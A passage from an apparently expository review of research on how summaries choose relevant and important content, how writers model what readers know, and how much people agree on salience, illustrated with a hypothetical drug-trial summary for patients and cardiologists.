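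Peyrard allows K to describe a reader's interests as well as her knowledge, by giving low values to whatever she wants to hear about. On the right-hand side of the table, the injury has a K value of 0.01, which raises its target to 0.81, or about 120 of the 150 words. That is more than most patients would want, but the larger problem is that somebody had to decide that liver damage matters to this patient and then choose 0.01 to express it. A suitable K can produce any set of positive targets, because each k can be set in proportion to d divided by the desired target. This leaves Peyrard's theory in much the same position as the weather model, unless someone can measure K separately, for instance by testing what the patient knows.

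Using K for both purposes also causes problems. A patient with an old liver complaint may already know all about the danger and still want the summary to cover it, so her K for the injury should be both high and low. And because the values of K must sum to 1, they describe only how a reader's knowledge is divided among the units, without showing how much she knows in total. A patient who knows nothing about any of the three units and a cardiologist who knows all three equally well would each have a K of one third for every unit, so they would get the same summary.

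The formula is also very sensitive to small values of K. Peyrard's simplest version of K gives 0 to anything the reader doesn't know, and the formula then divides by zero. A developer has to replace the 0 with a small number, and 0.001 gives a very different summary from 0.01. The alternative rule d × (1 − k) doesn't have this problem. For the K in the right-hand half of the table, it gives 0.26, 0.53 and 0.21, and the method still scores higher than the injury.

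Peyrard's ideal summary uses only information in the source, so a fact that the trial report never mentions has a d of 0 and a target of 0, whatever the reader knows. For example, if the report doesn't mention that yellowing skin is a reason to call the doctor, the ideal summary won't mention it either.

Peyrard also proposes measuring how open a choice of content is by the entropy of the targets. The entropy is 1.31 bits for the first set in the table and 0.87 bits for the second. Two good writers could reasonably differ more over the first patient's summary, because no single unit dominates it.

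### A test on news summaries

Peyrard tested the theory on summaries from the Text Analysis Conference, a shared evaluation that received 57 summarising systems in 2008 and 55 in 2009. In the generic task, systems summarised ten documents on a topic. In the update task, they summarised ten more for a reader who had already seen the first ten. Human assessors compared the content of each summary with four summaries written by people and gave more credit to content that several of the four included, so the theory of importance was tested against a measure of salience.

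Peyrard didn't have units of meaning to count, so he used words instead. For the update task, K was the word frequencies in the first ten documents. For the generic task, K gave every word in the source documents the same value. α and β were both 1.

The measure of success was Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Peyrard's score reached 0.294 on the generic task, against 0.225 for the best baseline, which measures how far a summary's word frequencies differ from the source's. On the update task it reached 0.211, against 0.205 for a 1969 scoring rule that uses word frequency, cue words, overlap with the title and position in the text. Leaving ties aside, the formula and the assessors ordered about 65% of pairs the same way on the generic task and about 61% on the update task, compared with the 50% expected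 by chance.

The generic result is the more impressive of the two, but it is hard to credit to the theory. If K is the same for every word, the formula divides everything by the same number, and the targets are just the source's word frequencies. The score should then rank summaries exactly as the baseline that used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between summary and source did, and that baseline scored 0.204. The difference presumably comes from implementation details, such as the treatment of words that don't appear in the sources. In the update task, K did carry information about the reader, and the lead over the best baseline was 0.006. Peyrard reports that both leads were statistically significant.

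The score also separated human summaries from machine ones more reliably than the best baseline. Still, Peyrard is cautious about all these results, because words are neither atomic nor independent pieces of meaning and the paper calls its choice of K "rather arbitrary". Peyrard suggests that later researchers could learn K, α and β from data by finding the values that best match people's judgements. That might well predict better, but the formula would then be a compact model of salience and would miss the same things.

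### What language models keep

Language models summarise without anyone giving them a formula for importance. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) worked out what models treat as important by having them write shorter and shorter summaries. A model with room for only ten words should keep what it ranks highest. The researchers asked 13 models for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length, for four kinds of text: 200 abstracts of randomised trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Only models that could read long texts summarised the meetings. The researchers chose texts that are mostly unusual to summarise, so that the models would have few ready-made examples to fall back on.

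To compare summaries that used different words, they wrote a list of questions for each kind of text, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" The list for the trials had 21 questions. A language model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims, and another program checked how many of those claims each summary supported. If a ten-word summary still answers a question, the model that wrote it gives priority to that information.

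The models were clearly more likely to keep some kinds of information than others. Their ten-word summaries of trials already included the focus of the study and the condition being treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a topic appeared in the abstracts didn't fully explain what the models kept. Only 26% of the trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but when they did, the models kept a fairly steady amount of that information.

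The models' choices were also very stable. When a model summarised the same texts again, its ranking of the questions correlated with the earlier one at about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. But a baseline that picked its content at random scored 0.92, because some questions are easier to answer by accident. Agreement on individual claims is better evidence of stability. Between a model's repeated summaries, this agreement was about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other texts, where 0 is chance.

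Trienes and colleagues then asked the models to rate the importance of each question directly, from 1 to 5. The ratings varied more between runs than the models' choices of what to keep in their summaries. They also correlated poorly with those choices, with correlations ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. Developers therefore can't rely on these models' ratings to predict what they will leave out.

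Eighteen experts, including three physicians for the trials, rated the same questions. The highest average correlation with the experts was 0.35 for models' choices (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.53 for models' ratings (GPT-4o). GPT-4o's choices reached only 0.25, little better than the random baseline of 0.22. The experts didn't fully agree with each other, which limits how well any model could have done.

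All three physicians gave 5 out of 5 to the question of which significant statistical results the trial reported, while the models' summaries scored 2.5 when converted to the same scale. The physicians rated the study's implications and recommendations at 2.0, while the summaries scored 4.6. One physician wrote that readers should decide about implications for themselves.

Some of this gap may come from the measurements. The physicians rated how much a question matters, while a summary's score depends on how many details of the answer it keeps, so a summary of a long list of statistical results can score low even if it keeps the main one. The comparison also used the 200-word summaries, and the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so the models didn't have to leave out much, though shorter summaries of the trials gave similar correlations. Trienes and colleagues warn that the experts'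 ratings are not a gold standard, because people may not follow their own ratings when they write summaries.

### Newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. Researchers have studied similar questions in newer systems, but none of the experiments below reused the experts' ratings.

*What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Peyrard co-wrote, is the closest in method. Seven models, the newest being DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote ten summaries of each text at lengths from 10 to 100 words, and the researchers counted how many of the ten contained each word. The models' priorities were similar to one another and far from those of older methods based on word frequency or on taking the opening words, with human summaries in between. Models from the same family were more alike, which Trienes and colleagues had not consistently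 found. Counting words is a crude way to compare content, since a summary that says "liver damage" gets no credit for "hepatotoxicity".

In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) gave three models from this year (GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and a smaller Qwen model) documents split into clauses and asked them to pick the most important ones. A clause counted as right if it contributed to at least one of five human summaries. The models scored 0.26, 0.43 and 0.16 respectively on F1, a measure that is high only if a model finds most of the right clauses and picks few wrong ones.

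The low scores were largely due to how many clauses the models picked. About 74% of the clauses that GPT-5.6-terra picked appeared in human summaries, but it picked so few that it found only 16% of the clauses it was supposed to find. After seeing one worked example, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.5. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, which may have lowered the scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that "the most important" is a vague instruction than that the models have poor judgement. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without proving it, that inclusion in summaries is the right target.

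*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers, who work at the highlighting company Glasp, used passages that readers had marked on 120 web documents, each with at least 12 readers. They asked models to rank each document's sentences by importance and kept the top fifth. Readers tend to mark early and long sentences, and a model could score well just by picking those, so the researchers compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length and position in the same document. GPT-5.4's top fifth included 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the matched, less popular ones.

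On the 92 documents where the comparison was possible, GPT-5.4 predicted the crowd's highlights about as well as one reader did, scoring 0.184 against 0.182, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.230. On the full set, Luhn's 1958 rule scored 0.088, nearly half of GPT-5.4's 0.196, so counting words evidently helps predict what people highlight. GPT-5.4 did about twice as well when asked what was important enough to keep as when asked what a typical reader would highlight.

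Nakayashiki and Watanabe discuss the apparent conflict between their results and the weak correlations that Trienes and colleagues found, but don't resolve it. Better models might explain part of it, but the tasks also differed. In one, people highlighted sentences on pages they had chosen to read, and in the other, they rated questions about trials in general. Neither task measures what readers needed to know. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's models also ranked sentences rather than writing summaries, and even in the older experiment, the best models came closer to the experts when rating importance than when summarising.

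In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025), recent language models judged the importance of single sentences well. But when told to write a summary that kept everything important, they wrote very short ones that covered much less than the instruction asked for. Having a model judge the sentences first, then producing the summary in a separate step, kept far more of the important content without making the summary longer.

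## What an audience knows and what background it needs

A writer can't tell from the trial report whether a reader knows what hepatotoxicity is. After deciding that the liver injury is relevant and important, the writer still has to work out what the reader knows and explain only what is missing.

### Common ground

Common ground is what a speaker and audience both take for granted, and assume the other takes for granted too. *Common Ground*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, defines a proposition as common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. People can accept a proposition without believing it. A doctor who thinks the heart-drug trial was badly run may still accept its results while she and her patient discuss what they would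 mean for him.

Conversations can fail without the "and so on." Suppose a doctor switches a patient from drug A to drug B, and the pharmacy messages her online about the change. The doctor can see on his screen that she has read the message, but she doesn't know that he can see this. He then tells her, "Keep taking the heart drug," and means B. She knows about the switch, and he knows that she knows, but she doesn't know that he knows that she knows. As far as she can tell, he may think the message hasn't reached her yet and mean that she should keep taking A until it does.

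Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981), showed how to build examples like this that fail at higher and higher levels. Speakers could never finish checking every level, yet they say things like "the heart drug" without a noticeable pause.

Clark and Marshall answered that people look for a single piece of evidence that lets them assume all the levels at once. If the doctor and the patient are looking at the message together, and each can see the other looking, both can treat the switch as common ground. Something one of them has just said to the other works in much the same way. So does belonging to the same community, which lets two cardiologists who have never met assume they both know what a stent is. These shortcuts sometimes fail because they rely on further assumptions, for instance that the other person is paying attention.

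*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that Clark and Susan Brennan called the work of establishing mutual understanding "grounding". People move on once they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, even if they aren't certain. If a listener looks lost, the speaker can try again. In experiments from the 1960s, pairs of people who had to describe unfamiliar patterns over the telephone developed shared names for them, which made later descriptions more efficient.

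The writer of a summary gets no such feedback. He can rely on whatever his earlier sentences have explained, but before the first sentence he can only infer what readers know from the communities they belong to. That works fairly well for cardiologists, who have had similar training, but less well for patients, who may have little in common except a diagnosis.

### A speaker who simulates a listener

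Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). In what researchers now call the Rational Speech Acts model, a speaker works out what a listener would conclude from each possible word and favours the words that would lead the listener to the right conclusion.

A speaker may use only one word to tell a listener which of three objects he means: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects, so a listener who takes it literally has a 1 in 2 chance of picking the right one. "Circle" fits only one. A speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue", because "circle" is twice as informative. If he means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so he says each half the time.

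A listener who hears "blue" can reverse this reasoning. The speaker would have said it with probability 1/2 if he meant the blue square and 1/3 if he meant the blue circle. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now give the square a probability of 0.6.

In the notation that later researchers commonly use, the probability that the speaker chooses words *u* to convey *w* is

S(u | w) ∝ exp( α · [ log L(w | u) − C(u) ] ).

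The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". L(w | u) is the probability that the simulated listener gives to *w* after hearing *u*, C(u) is the cost of the words, and α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best option. The guide in the mushroom experiments was this speaker with usefulness added.

Now suppose a reader knows that the heart drug injured one organ and thinks the liver, the kidneys and the lungs equally likely. The writer can put "hepatotoxicity" or "damage to the liver", with a penalty of 0.1 per word. Anyone can learn from the plain wording that it was the liver. A cardiologist can also learn this from "hepatotoxicity", but a patient who has never seen the word still gives the liver a probability of 1/3. With α set to 5, the writer chooses the plain wording 98% of the time for this patient and 18% of the time for the cardiologist.

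The two results differ only in whether the reader knows the word, which the model can't determine. Somebody has to supply that, along with what the reader expected beforehand, which other wordings were available and the penalty for using each one. Frank and Goodman could assume that their participants knew the word "blue", and they measured listeners' expectations by asking a separate group of people. A writer who doesn't know whether his reader understands "hepatotoxicity" can average over both possibilities. With the numbers above, the plain wording scores higher once the chance that she doesn't know the word passes 27%.

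### The curse of knowledge

Writers have to estimate such chances all the time, and psychologists have found that people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this bias in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). In their experiments, better-informed people had to predict the judgements of less-informed people, and couldn't ignore what they knew even when they would have earned more by doing so.

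The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford. She asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table. The tappers, who heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs. The listeners heard only the taps and recognised 3 out of 120.

Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999) is more relevant to writing summaries than the tapping study is, because it deals with knowledge people build up through practice. She asked people to predict how long beginners would take to do a complex task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions, and techniques meant to stop them underestimating the time didn't help much. People with intermediate experience may be better judges of what beginners find hard.

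This complicates collecting training data, because physicians are the obvious people to write or check medical summaries. Two physicians corrected the lay summaries in the dataset by Salvi and colleagues, and they may have found them clearer than a layperson would.

### When to explain a term

If R is everything a reader must know for some purpose and K is what she already knows, the background she needs is the part of R that isn't in K. This K can be empty, unlike the K in Peyrard's formula, which divides a reader's knowledge into shares.

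What the audience needs and what it already knows both matter. A patient deciding whether to take the heart drug needs to know that hepatotoxicity is liver damage, but not how the drug causes it. A medical student preparing for an exam may need the mechanism and already know the word. R also has to include whatever the explanations depend on, because telling the patient that hepatotoxicity is "injury to the hepatic parenchyma" replaces one unknown term with two.

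A simple rule covers the decision whether to define a term. Let p be the probability that the reader doesn't know it, L the loss to her if she doesn't and gets no definition, and c the cost of the extra words. Leaving the definition out has an expected loss of p × L, and putting it in costs c, so the writer should define the term when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

Suppose the extra words in a definition carry a penalty of 1, and leaving a term undefined for a reader who doesn't know it carries a loss of 8. The writer should then define a term when more than 1/8 (12.5%) of the audience doesn't know it. If 70% of patients and 2% of cardiologists don't know "hepatotoxicity", the expected loss from leaving it undefined is 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 for patients and 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 for cardiologists. Only the loss for patients exceeds the penalty of 1, so the writer should define the term only for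 them.

The rule can also favour leaving out the definition of a word that many readers don't know. If 40% of patients don't know "placebo" but lose only 1.5 by not knowing it, the expected loss is 0.6, which is too small to justify the definition. The rule also assumes that a definition helps every reader who needs it. If it helps only half of them, the threshold doubles to 0.25.

For a single summary that both groups will read, p depends on the mix of patients and cardiologists. The expected loss exceeds c once patients make up more than about 15% of readers, and under the rule every cardiologist then has to read a definition that almost none of them needs. Pooling ratings from different audiences has a similar effect. A web page that shows a definition only when someone taps the word avoids most of this problem because it brings c close to zero.

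Estimating p and L is harder. A developer can estimate p by testing a sample of readers on their vocabulary or, with less effort, from how common a word is in ordinary text. Either method gives a group average, which may not fit a particular patient, such as a retired nurse. A conversational system can also look at the words the patient uses, or ask her what she knows. Writers who guess p instead will tend to guess too low because of the curse of knowledge. A physician who thinks that only 10% of patients don't know "hepatotoxicity" calculates an expected loss of 0.8 and leaves out the definition, although the true expected loss is more than five times the burden of including it.

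Vocabulary tests can't measure L, the loss from not understanding a word, because it depends on what the reader would do differently if she understood. In the earlier calculation about the hidden liver condition, knowing about it was worth 5 to the patient when its probability was 0.05, but was worth only 0.06 at the trial's own rate of liver injury. Suppose she loses all of that value if she doesn't understand the word, and the added words of a definition are a loss of 1 on the same scale. The expected loss without a definition is then 3.5 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so by the rule the word should be defined for her in the first case but not in the second.

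### Datasets of missing background

Researchers have mostly avoided estimating p and L separately. Instead, they have collected people's judgements about what a text leaves unclear. How useful these judgements are depends largely on which reader the annotators had in mind.

In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) had people rewrite single sentences from Wikipedia so that each could be understood without the preceding text and was true under the same conditions as the original in context. For example, a rewrite of "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" has to name the Croatian football team and the World Cup. In the trial report, "It occurred in three patients" would become "Liver injury occurred in three patients who took the drug".

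The 28 annotators judged whether a sentence could be rewritten with small edits and, if so, rewrote it. They produced one version of each of 11,290 training sentences and five of each sentence used for evaluation. Their agreement on whether a sentence could be rewritten was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and about a third of edits matched one that another annotator had made. Much of this variation was harmless, because a sentence often has several good rewrites. Four of the researchers checked 100 examples and found 88% both correct and fluent.

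Some of the annotators' disagreement was about what readers would know. Given a sentence about *The American Baking Competition*, one annotator added that it was a reality television series and another didn't. Choi and colleagues hadn't specified the reader's knowledge, and told annotators to use their best judgement. They also chose Wikipedia topics that need little background, after finding medical and mathematical articles harder. So the dataset mainly records background that even an expert would lack without seeing the rest of the page. The best model they trained, a version of Google's T5, resolved the missing context correctly in 67.5% of a sample, compared with 78.5% for people. Developers have long since replaced T5, so that gap is now mostly of historical interest.

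Professional editors at Newsela rewrite news articles for different school grades, with a particular reader in mind. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, looked for sentences that these editors had added to the versions for the youngest readers. A program picked out 6,207 sentences with no match in the original article. People checked 4,178 of them and found that 1,299 contained new explanatory content. In an article on Egyptian mummies, for example, the editors had added that an artery is a tube that moves blood through the body, and that an artery could show whether the person had been healthy.

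Of those two additions, the definition of an artery would fit in any article, but the second sentence explains why anyone would look at a mummy's arteries. Annotators rated only 406 of the 1,299 additions as low in "contextual specificity", the level typical of plain definitions. The threshold rule therefore covers only part of the background that editors supply, unless the writer applies it to missing reasoning steps as well as terms. Two experts agreed fairly well on which sentences were real additions (0.75), but experts and paid online workers agreed much less (0.37).

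Srikanth and Li then had GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write explanations at places where an editor had added one. They left out the question of when to explain, which the threshold rule addresses, because it depends on what the writer believes about readers' knowledge and reading ability. The Newsela articles do contain evidence about this question, but only for readers of one age, since every place where an editor added nothing also reflects a decision.

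Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2024), in *Which questions should I answer?*, studied missing background through the questions a text raises. They collected 1,766 questions, nearly all written by language models, that a curious reader might ask after a given sentence in a news article or TED talk. Two or three linguistics students rated each question from 1 to 5 for how much an answer would help a reader understand the text, with agreement between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the source. The ratings correlated at 0.65 with how fully the rest of the text answered the question, so writers seem to anticipate many of the questions that readers find salient.

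This is encouraging evidence that people share a sense of which gaps matter, but the students were similar readers. Wu and colleagues assume that actual readers are fairly similar to the writer's intended readers, and they warn against using the dataset where this assumption fails. It would fail, for example, for a patient reading a report written for cardiologists. A small model trained on the ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with them, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4, which was given instructions and examples. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that, at the time, training on a thousand or so examples taught a model more about salience than describing it in a prompt did.

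The dataset closest to the imaginary trial is *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 rewrote 104 abstracts of randomised trials in plain language. Annotators then compared each original with its plain version while imagining a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial better. Wherever the plain version had lost something that might matter to the patient, they wrote a question the patient could ask and its answer, producing 1,000 pairs. About three quarters of the pairs dealt with information that the plain version had made too vague, and the rest with information it had dropped. One plain version turned a finding about the function of an artery in the arm into a claim about "arm function".

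Annotators had to ask questions that a patient could think of. Trienes and colleagues treated the simplified text as the common ground, so a question could mention only what that text contained or implied, or what people generally know. An annotator couldn't ask whether a treatment worked in both "acute and chronic applications" if the patient had never read of such a distinction, but could ask over what timeframes it worked. This is a neat way to use the text as a stand-in for what the patient knows, but it assumes that she understood the text, and Trienes and colleagues set aside the possibility that she didn't.

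Two annotators working on the same abstract agreed moderately (0.50) about which sentences had lost information, but rarely marked the same words. The annotators were linguistics students imagining patients, and no patients tested whether the answers helped. Asking patients directly is also difficult, because people can't easily ask about things they don't know exist. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 found fewer than a third of the losses that people had identified, even counting partial matches, and half of its answers contained unexplained jargon.

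None of these datasets records p or L, and neither do the notes that people write to add missing context to social-media posts. When an editor explains "artery", a model can learn that she judged p × L to be greater than c, but not whether she explained it because she thought few children knew the word or because she thought not knowing it would spoil the article for them. The distinction matters when the audience changes, because new readers may have a different p but the same L.

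### Finding out what the other person knows

In conversation, a system can ask questions instead of guessing p from a description of the audience. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested how often models do so. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and fundraising, and looked for three things that people do to build common ground: asking clarifying questions to check what the other person meant, asking follow-up questions to learn more, and giving acknowledgements to show understanding. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified both the human's message and GPT-3.5's.

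On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions appeared in 28% of people's messages and 11% of the model's. Clarifying questions appeared in 3% of people's messages and none of the model's. When a student learning English said she was the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, her teacher asked whether she meant a head girl. GPT-3.5 congratulated her and told her it was a big responsibility.

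Besides asking more often, a model has to ask at the right moments, so Shaikh and colleagues measured whether the model used each act in the same places as the person had. In the emotional-support conversations, the model's agreement with the person on follow-up questions was 0.12, while agreement between two people, averaged over the three acts, was nearly 0.4. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings raised its follow-ups from 11% to 42% of messages, far above the human rate, but raised agreement only to 0.26. People don't agree closely on when to ask either, which limits how well any system could score.

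Shaikh and colleagues then looked for a cause in training. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate good answers. This had no detectable effect on how well it agreed with people about when to use each of the three acts. They then trained it on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better, using a method that learns directly from these comparisons, without a separate reward model. The longer this preference training went on, the less the model agreed with people.

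The frequencies changed less consistently. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, and the few clarifying questions also became slightly more common. The clearer problem was therefore timing. Shaikh and colleagues had started the preference training from whichever earlier version agreed best with people, so part of the first drop may be chance, but that wouldn't explain why agreement kept falling during training. Models that other researchers had trained on real human preferences also agreed with people about 40% less on average after that training.

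One possible reason is that the comparisons favour replies without questions. In the dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, against 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those judgements are synthetic, so they aren't direct evidence of what people prefer, but human raters who compare single replies have a similar reason to mark questions down, because a reply that asks "Are you a patient or a doctor?" contains no help yet. In the earlier example, asking who was reading was worth 2.5 points, but all of them came from the next message, so a reward model fitted to judgements of single replies is unlikely to learn about them.

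Later work supports this. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask what the user meant when they have to answer it. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This suggests that incentives are at least part of the problem, and the paper proposes training objectives that reward models for asking clarifying questions and admitting that a request is underspecified.

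A crude version of that reward would produce a system that asks everyone questions, much as the instruction to GPT-3.5 did. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), the follow-up to the 2023 study, introduced a benchmark that partly guards against this. Of its 1,740 tasks, 432 are labelled "no grounding", and the rest are split about evenly among three other categories, including disambiguation. A model that always asks a question shouldn't do well on all four.

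### Writing for a named audience

Telling a model who the reader is removes the need to ask, but the model still has to work out what that reader knows. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-Why* by having GPT-4 explain questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" to adults whose education ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. People who weren't told the intended level then judged which level each explanation suited, for 400 of the questions. About half of their judgements matched the intended level, where guessing would give a third. They judged most of the explanations to be for high-school readers.

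For comparison, Joshi and colleagues picked texts from the web for 40 of the questions, and these matched 79% of the time. That gap probably exaggerates the difference in skill. The texts for elementary readers came from a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" and those for graduates came from journals and research papers, so a judge could have relied on their style.

A second study asked readers about themselves and counted an explanation as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to the reader and connected it to something she already knew. This is close to the definition of needed background but leaves out whether she had any use for the concept. An explanation of why the sky is blue that mentions the "solar zenith angle" without defining it fails the second condition for most people. Readers found the web texts about 20% more informative than GPT-4's explanations. For people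 with graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of the questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level.

Joshi and colleagues also measured the readability of explanations for all 13,392 questions in their collection. GPT-4's explanations became harder to read as the intended level rose, but the model adjusted sentence length and vocabulary too little, and most explanations stayed between high school and college level. Education is also only a rough guide to knowledge, since a professor of law may know less about the sky than a keen amateur astronomer who left school at 18.

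In two studies from this year, language models did much better than people at identifying the audience an explanation was written for. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), a system of several models wrote explanations for different audiences, using data on diabetes and stroke, and three language-model judges matched every explanation to its intended audience. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested people on explanations of automated plans written for AI experts, experts in the field and non-experts. In its study of construction planning, they identified between 37% and 55% of the explanations correctly, depending on the intended reader. Different systems wrote the two sets of texts, so the results don't strictly conflict. But a developer who relied on model judges could easily conclude that the problem was solved, when the judges may have been responding to cues that people don't notice. Recognising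 the intended audience is also a weak test, because an explanation can be obviously "for patients" from its short words and kind tone and still never say what hepatotoxicity is.

*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) measured the texts themselves. It tested whether answers from models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rose on measures of complexity across five levels of audience. On one measure, "information", GPT-5.1's answers moved in the right direction from one level to the next 32% of the time when the levels ran from college student to senior researcher, and 51% of the time when they ran from child to expert. Under both sets of labels, the models separated the two lowest levels better than the higher ones. This pattern matches the trouble that physics graduates had with GPT-4, although greater complexity isn't the same as a better fit. In the drug trial, models may handle the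 difference between a patient and a cardiologist more easily than the difference between a cardiologist and a liver specialist. Each specialist would need the other's subject explained, and a label such as "expert" doesn't distinguish them.

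## Whether people agree on what is relevant and important

A system can learn relevance and importance from human summaries only if the people who write them roughly agree. If two good doctors summarise the heart-drug trial for the same patient and pick different facts, a developer has to decide whether the difference matters and, if it does, which doctor's choices to reward.

Researchers started measuring whether people agree on what is important soon after the first summarising programs appeared. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared the sentences that people picked to represent an article with those picked by programs that looked for frequent words, as in *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts*. The choices varied very little from one program to another. People agreed with each other more than chance would predict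 but much less than the programs did, and they agreed very little with the programs.

Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, found that people selecting representative sentences from an article weren't very consistent with each other or with themselves. Resnick took this to imply that an article has no single set of representative sentences, and suggested that it may have many equally good sets.

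Agreement was also modest, though better than chance, when people chose whole paragraphs. In *Automatic Text Summarization by paragraph Extraction*, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley had two people read each of 50 encyclopedia articles and mark the most important fifth of its paragraphs, or five paragraphs if the article was short. On average, one person's choice covered 46% of the other's. A random choice that always included the opening paragraph covered about 31% of a person's choice. Mitra and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement arose at the last step, when readers who had marked too many paragraphs dropped some more or less arbitrarily.

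Mitra and colleagues also compared programs with people. Their best programs had an average overlap of about 38% with the two people's choices, so a second person was still a better guide to the first person's choices than a program was. Selecting the paragraphs at the start of the article gave an overlap of about 39%. Mitra and colleagues concluded that their best programs did as well as people, but they based this on an overlap of about 46%, which compares each program only with whichever of the two people it matched better.

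Lin and Hovy report an agreement score of 0.40 between people's 100-word news summaries, while the best possible selection of sentences from the source would have scored 0.65. A program could therefore match one person's summary more closely than another person does. Above 0.40, a higher score may only mean the program has learned one writer's habits.

### Assessors who judge documents

People who build search engines have studied disagreement about relevance the longest, because they need human judgements of relevance to compare their systems. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, one assessor usually judges all the documents for a request. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees had two more assessors judge a sample of the same documents. The assessors' overlap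 was only about 0.36, where 1 would be complete agreement.

Differences between assessors' judgements had surprisingly little effect on the comparison of search systems. When Voorhees ranked the systems by different assessors' judgements, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, so about 19 out of 20 pairs of systems came out in the same order.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise on a 2019 TREC collection, using 43 queries that people had typed into Bing. Eight researchers judged short passages on a four-point scale, with two researchers judging each query. Agreement between those two and the original assessor ranged from 0.17 to 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 when the four grades were merged into two. The system rankings based on the new and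 original judgments still had a tau of about 0.9.

Averaging explains much of this stability. Suppose one search system is better than another, but an assessor's judgements favour it on only 60% of queries. Over 50 independent queries, the judgements will favour the better system on a majority of queries about 90% of the time. Assessors also tend to disagree about borderline documents, and these disagreements often affect competing systems in similar ways.

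A reward function's task is harder because it has to score individual summaries. In *A Comparison of Rankings Produced by Summarization Evaluation Measures*, Donaway, Drummey and Mather examined a common scoring method, which counts how many sentences a summary shares with one that a person extracted. When they used a different person's extract as the standard, the new ranking of summaries was uncorrelated with the old one.

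Some of the disagreement arises because the measure crudely counts shared sentences. One human extract, from an article about a failed trade proposal by President Clinton, had three sentences. Replacing the third with a sentence that explained the proposal lowered a summary's score by the same amount as replacing it with one about countries that had yet to finish some unnamed process. Counting shared facts would fix this, but two people can also choose different facts.

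Training on thousands of documents averages out random errors, much as TREC's rankings do, but it doesn't correct for habits that most judges share.

### Why people disagree

People can agree on what is important in a document and still extract different sentences from it. Donaway and colleagues describe two extracts from a newspaper article about the film *The Prince of Tides* that have no sentence in common, although both are about the violin playing in the film. They attribute this disagreement to synonymy. A third person's extract was about the film's delayed opening, so that person disagreed with the other two about the article's focus.

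Noise also causes disagreement. A physician may rate the liver injury 4 out of 5 on Monday and 3 on Friday without having changed her mind. A developer can measure noise by asking the same people the same question twice, and reduce it by averaging more ratings.

Comparing each person's ratings with their own later ratings helps show how much of the disagreement between people is noise. Suppose two physicians rate every fact in the trial report. Each physician's ratings correlate at 0.8 with her own ratings a month later, and at 0.5 with the other physician's. If the errors are random, the correlation between their underlying judgements is about 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.63, so noise explains only some of their disagreement. In the study by Trienes and colleagues, correlations between experts' ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and without repeated ratings we can't tell how much of that spread was noise.

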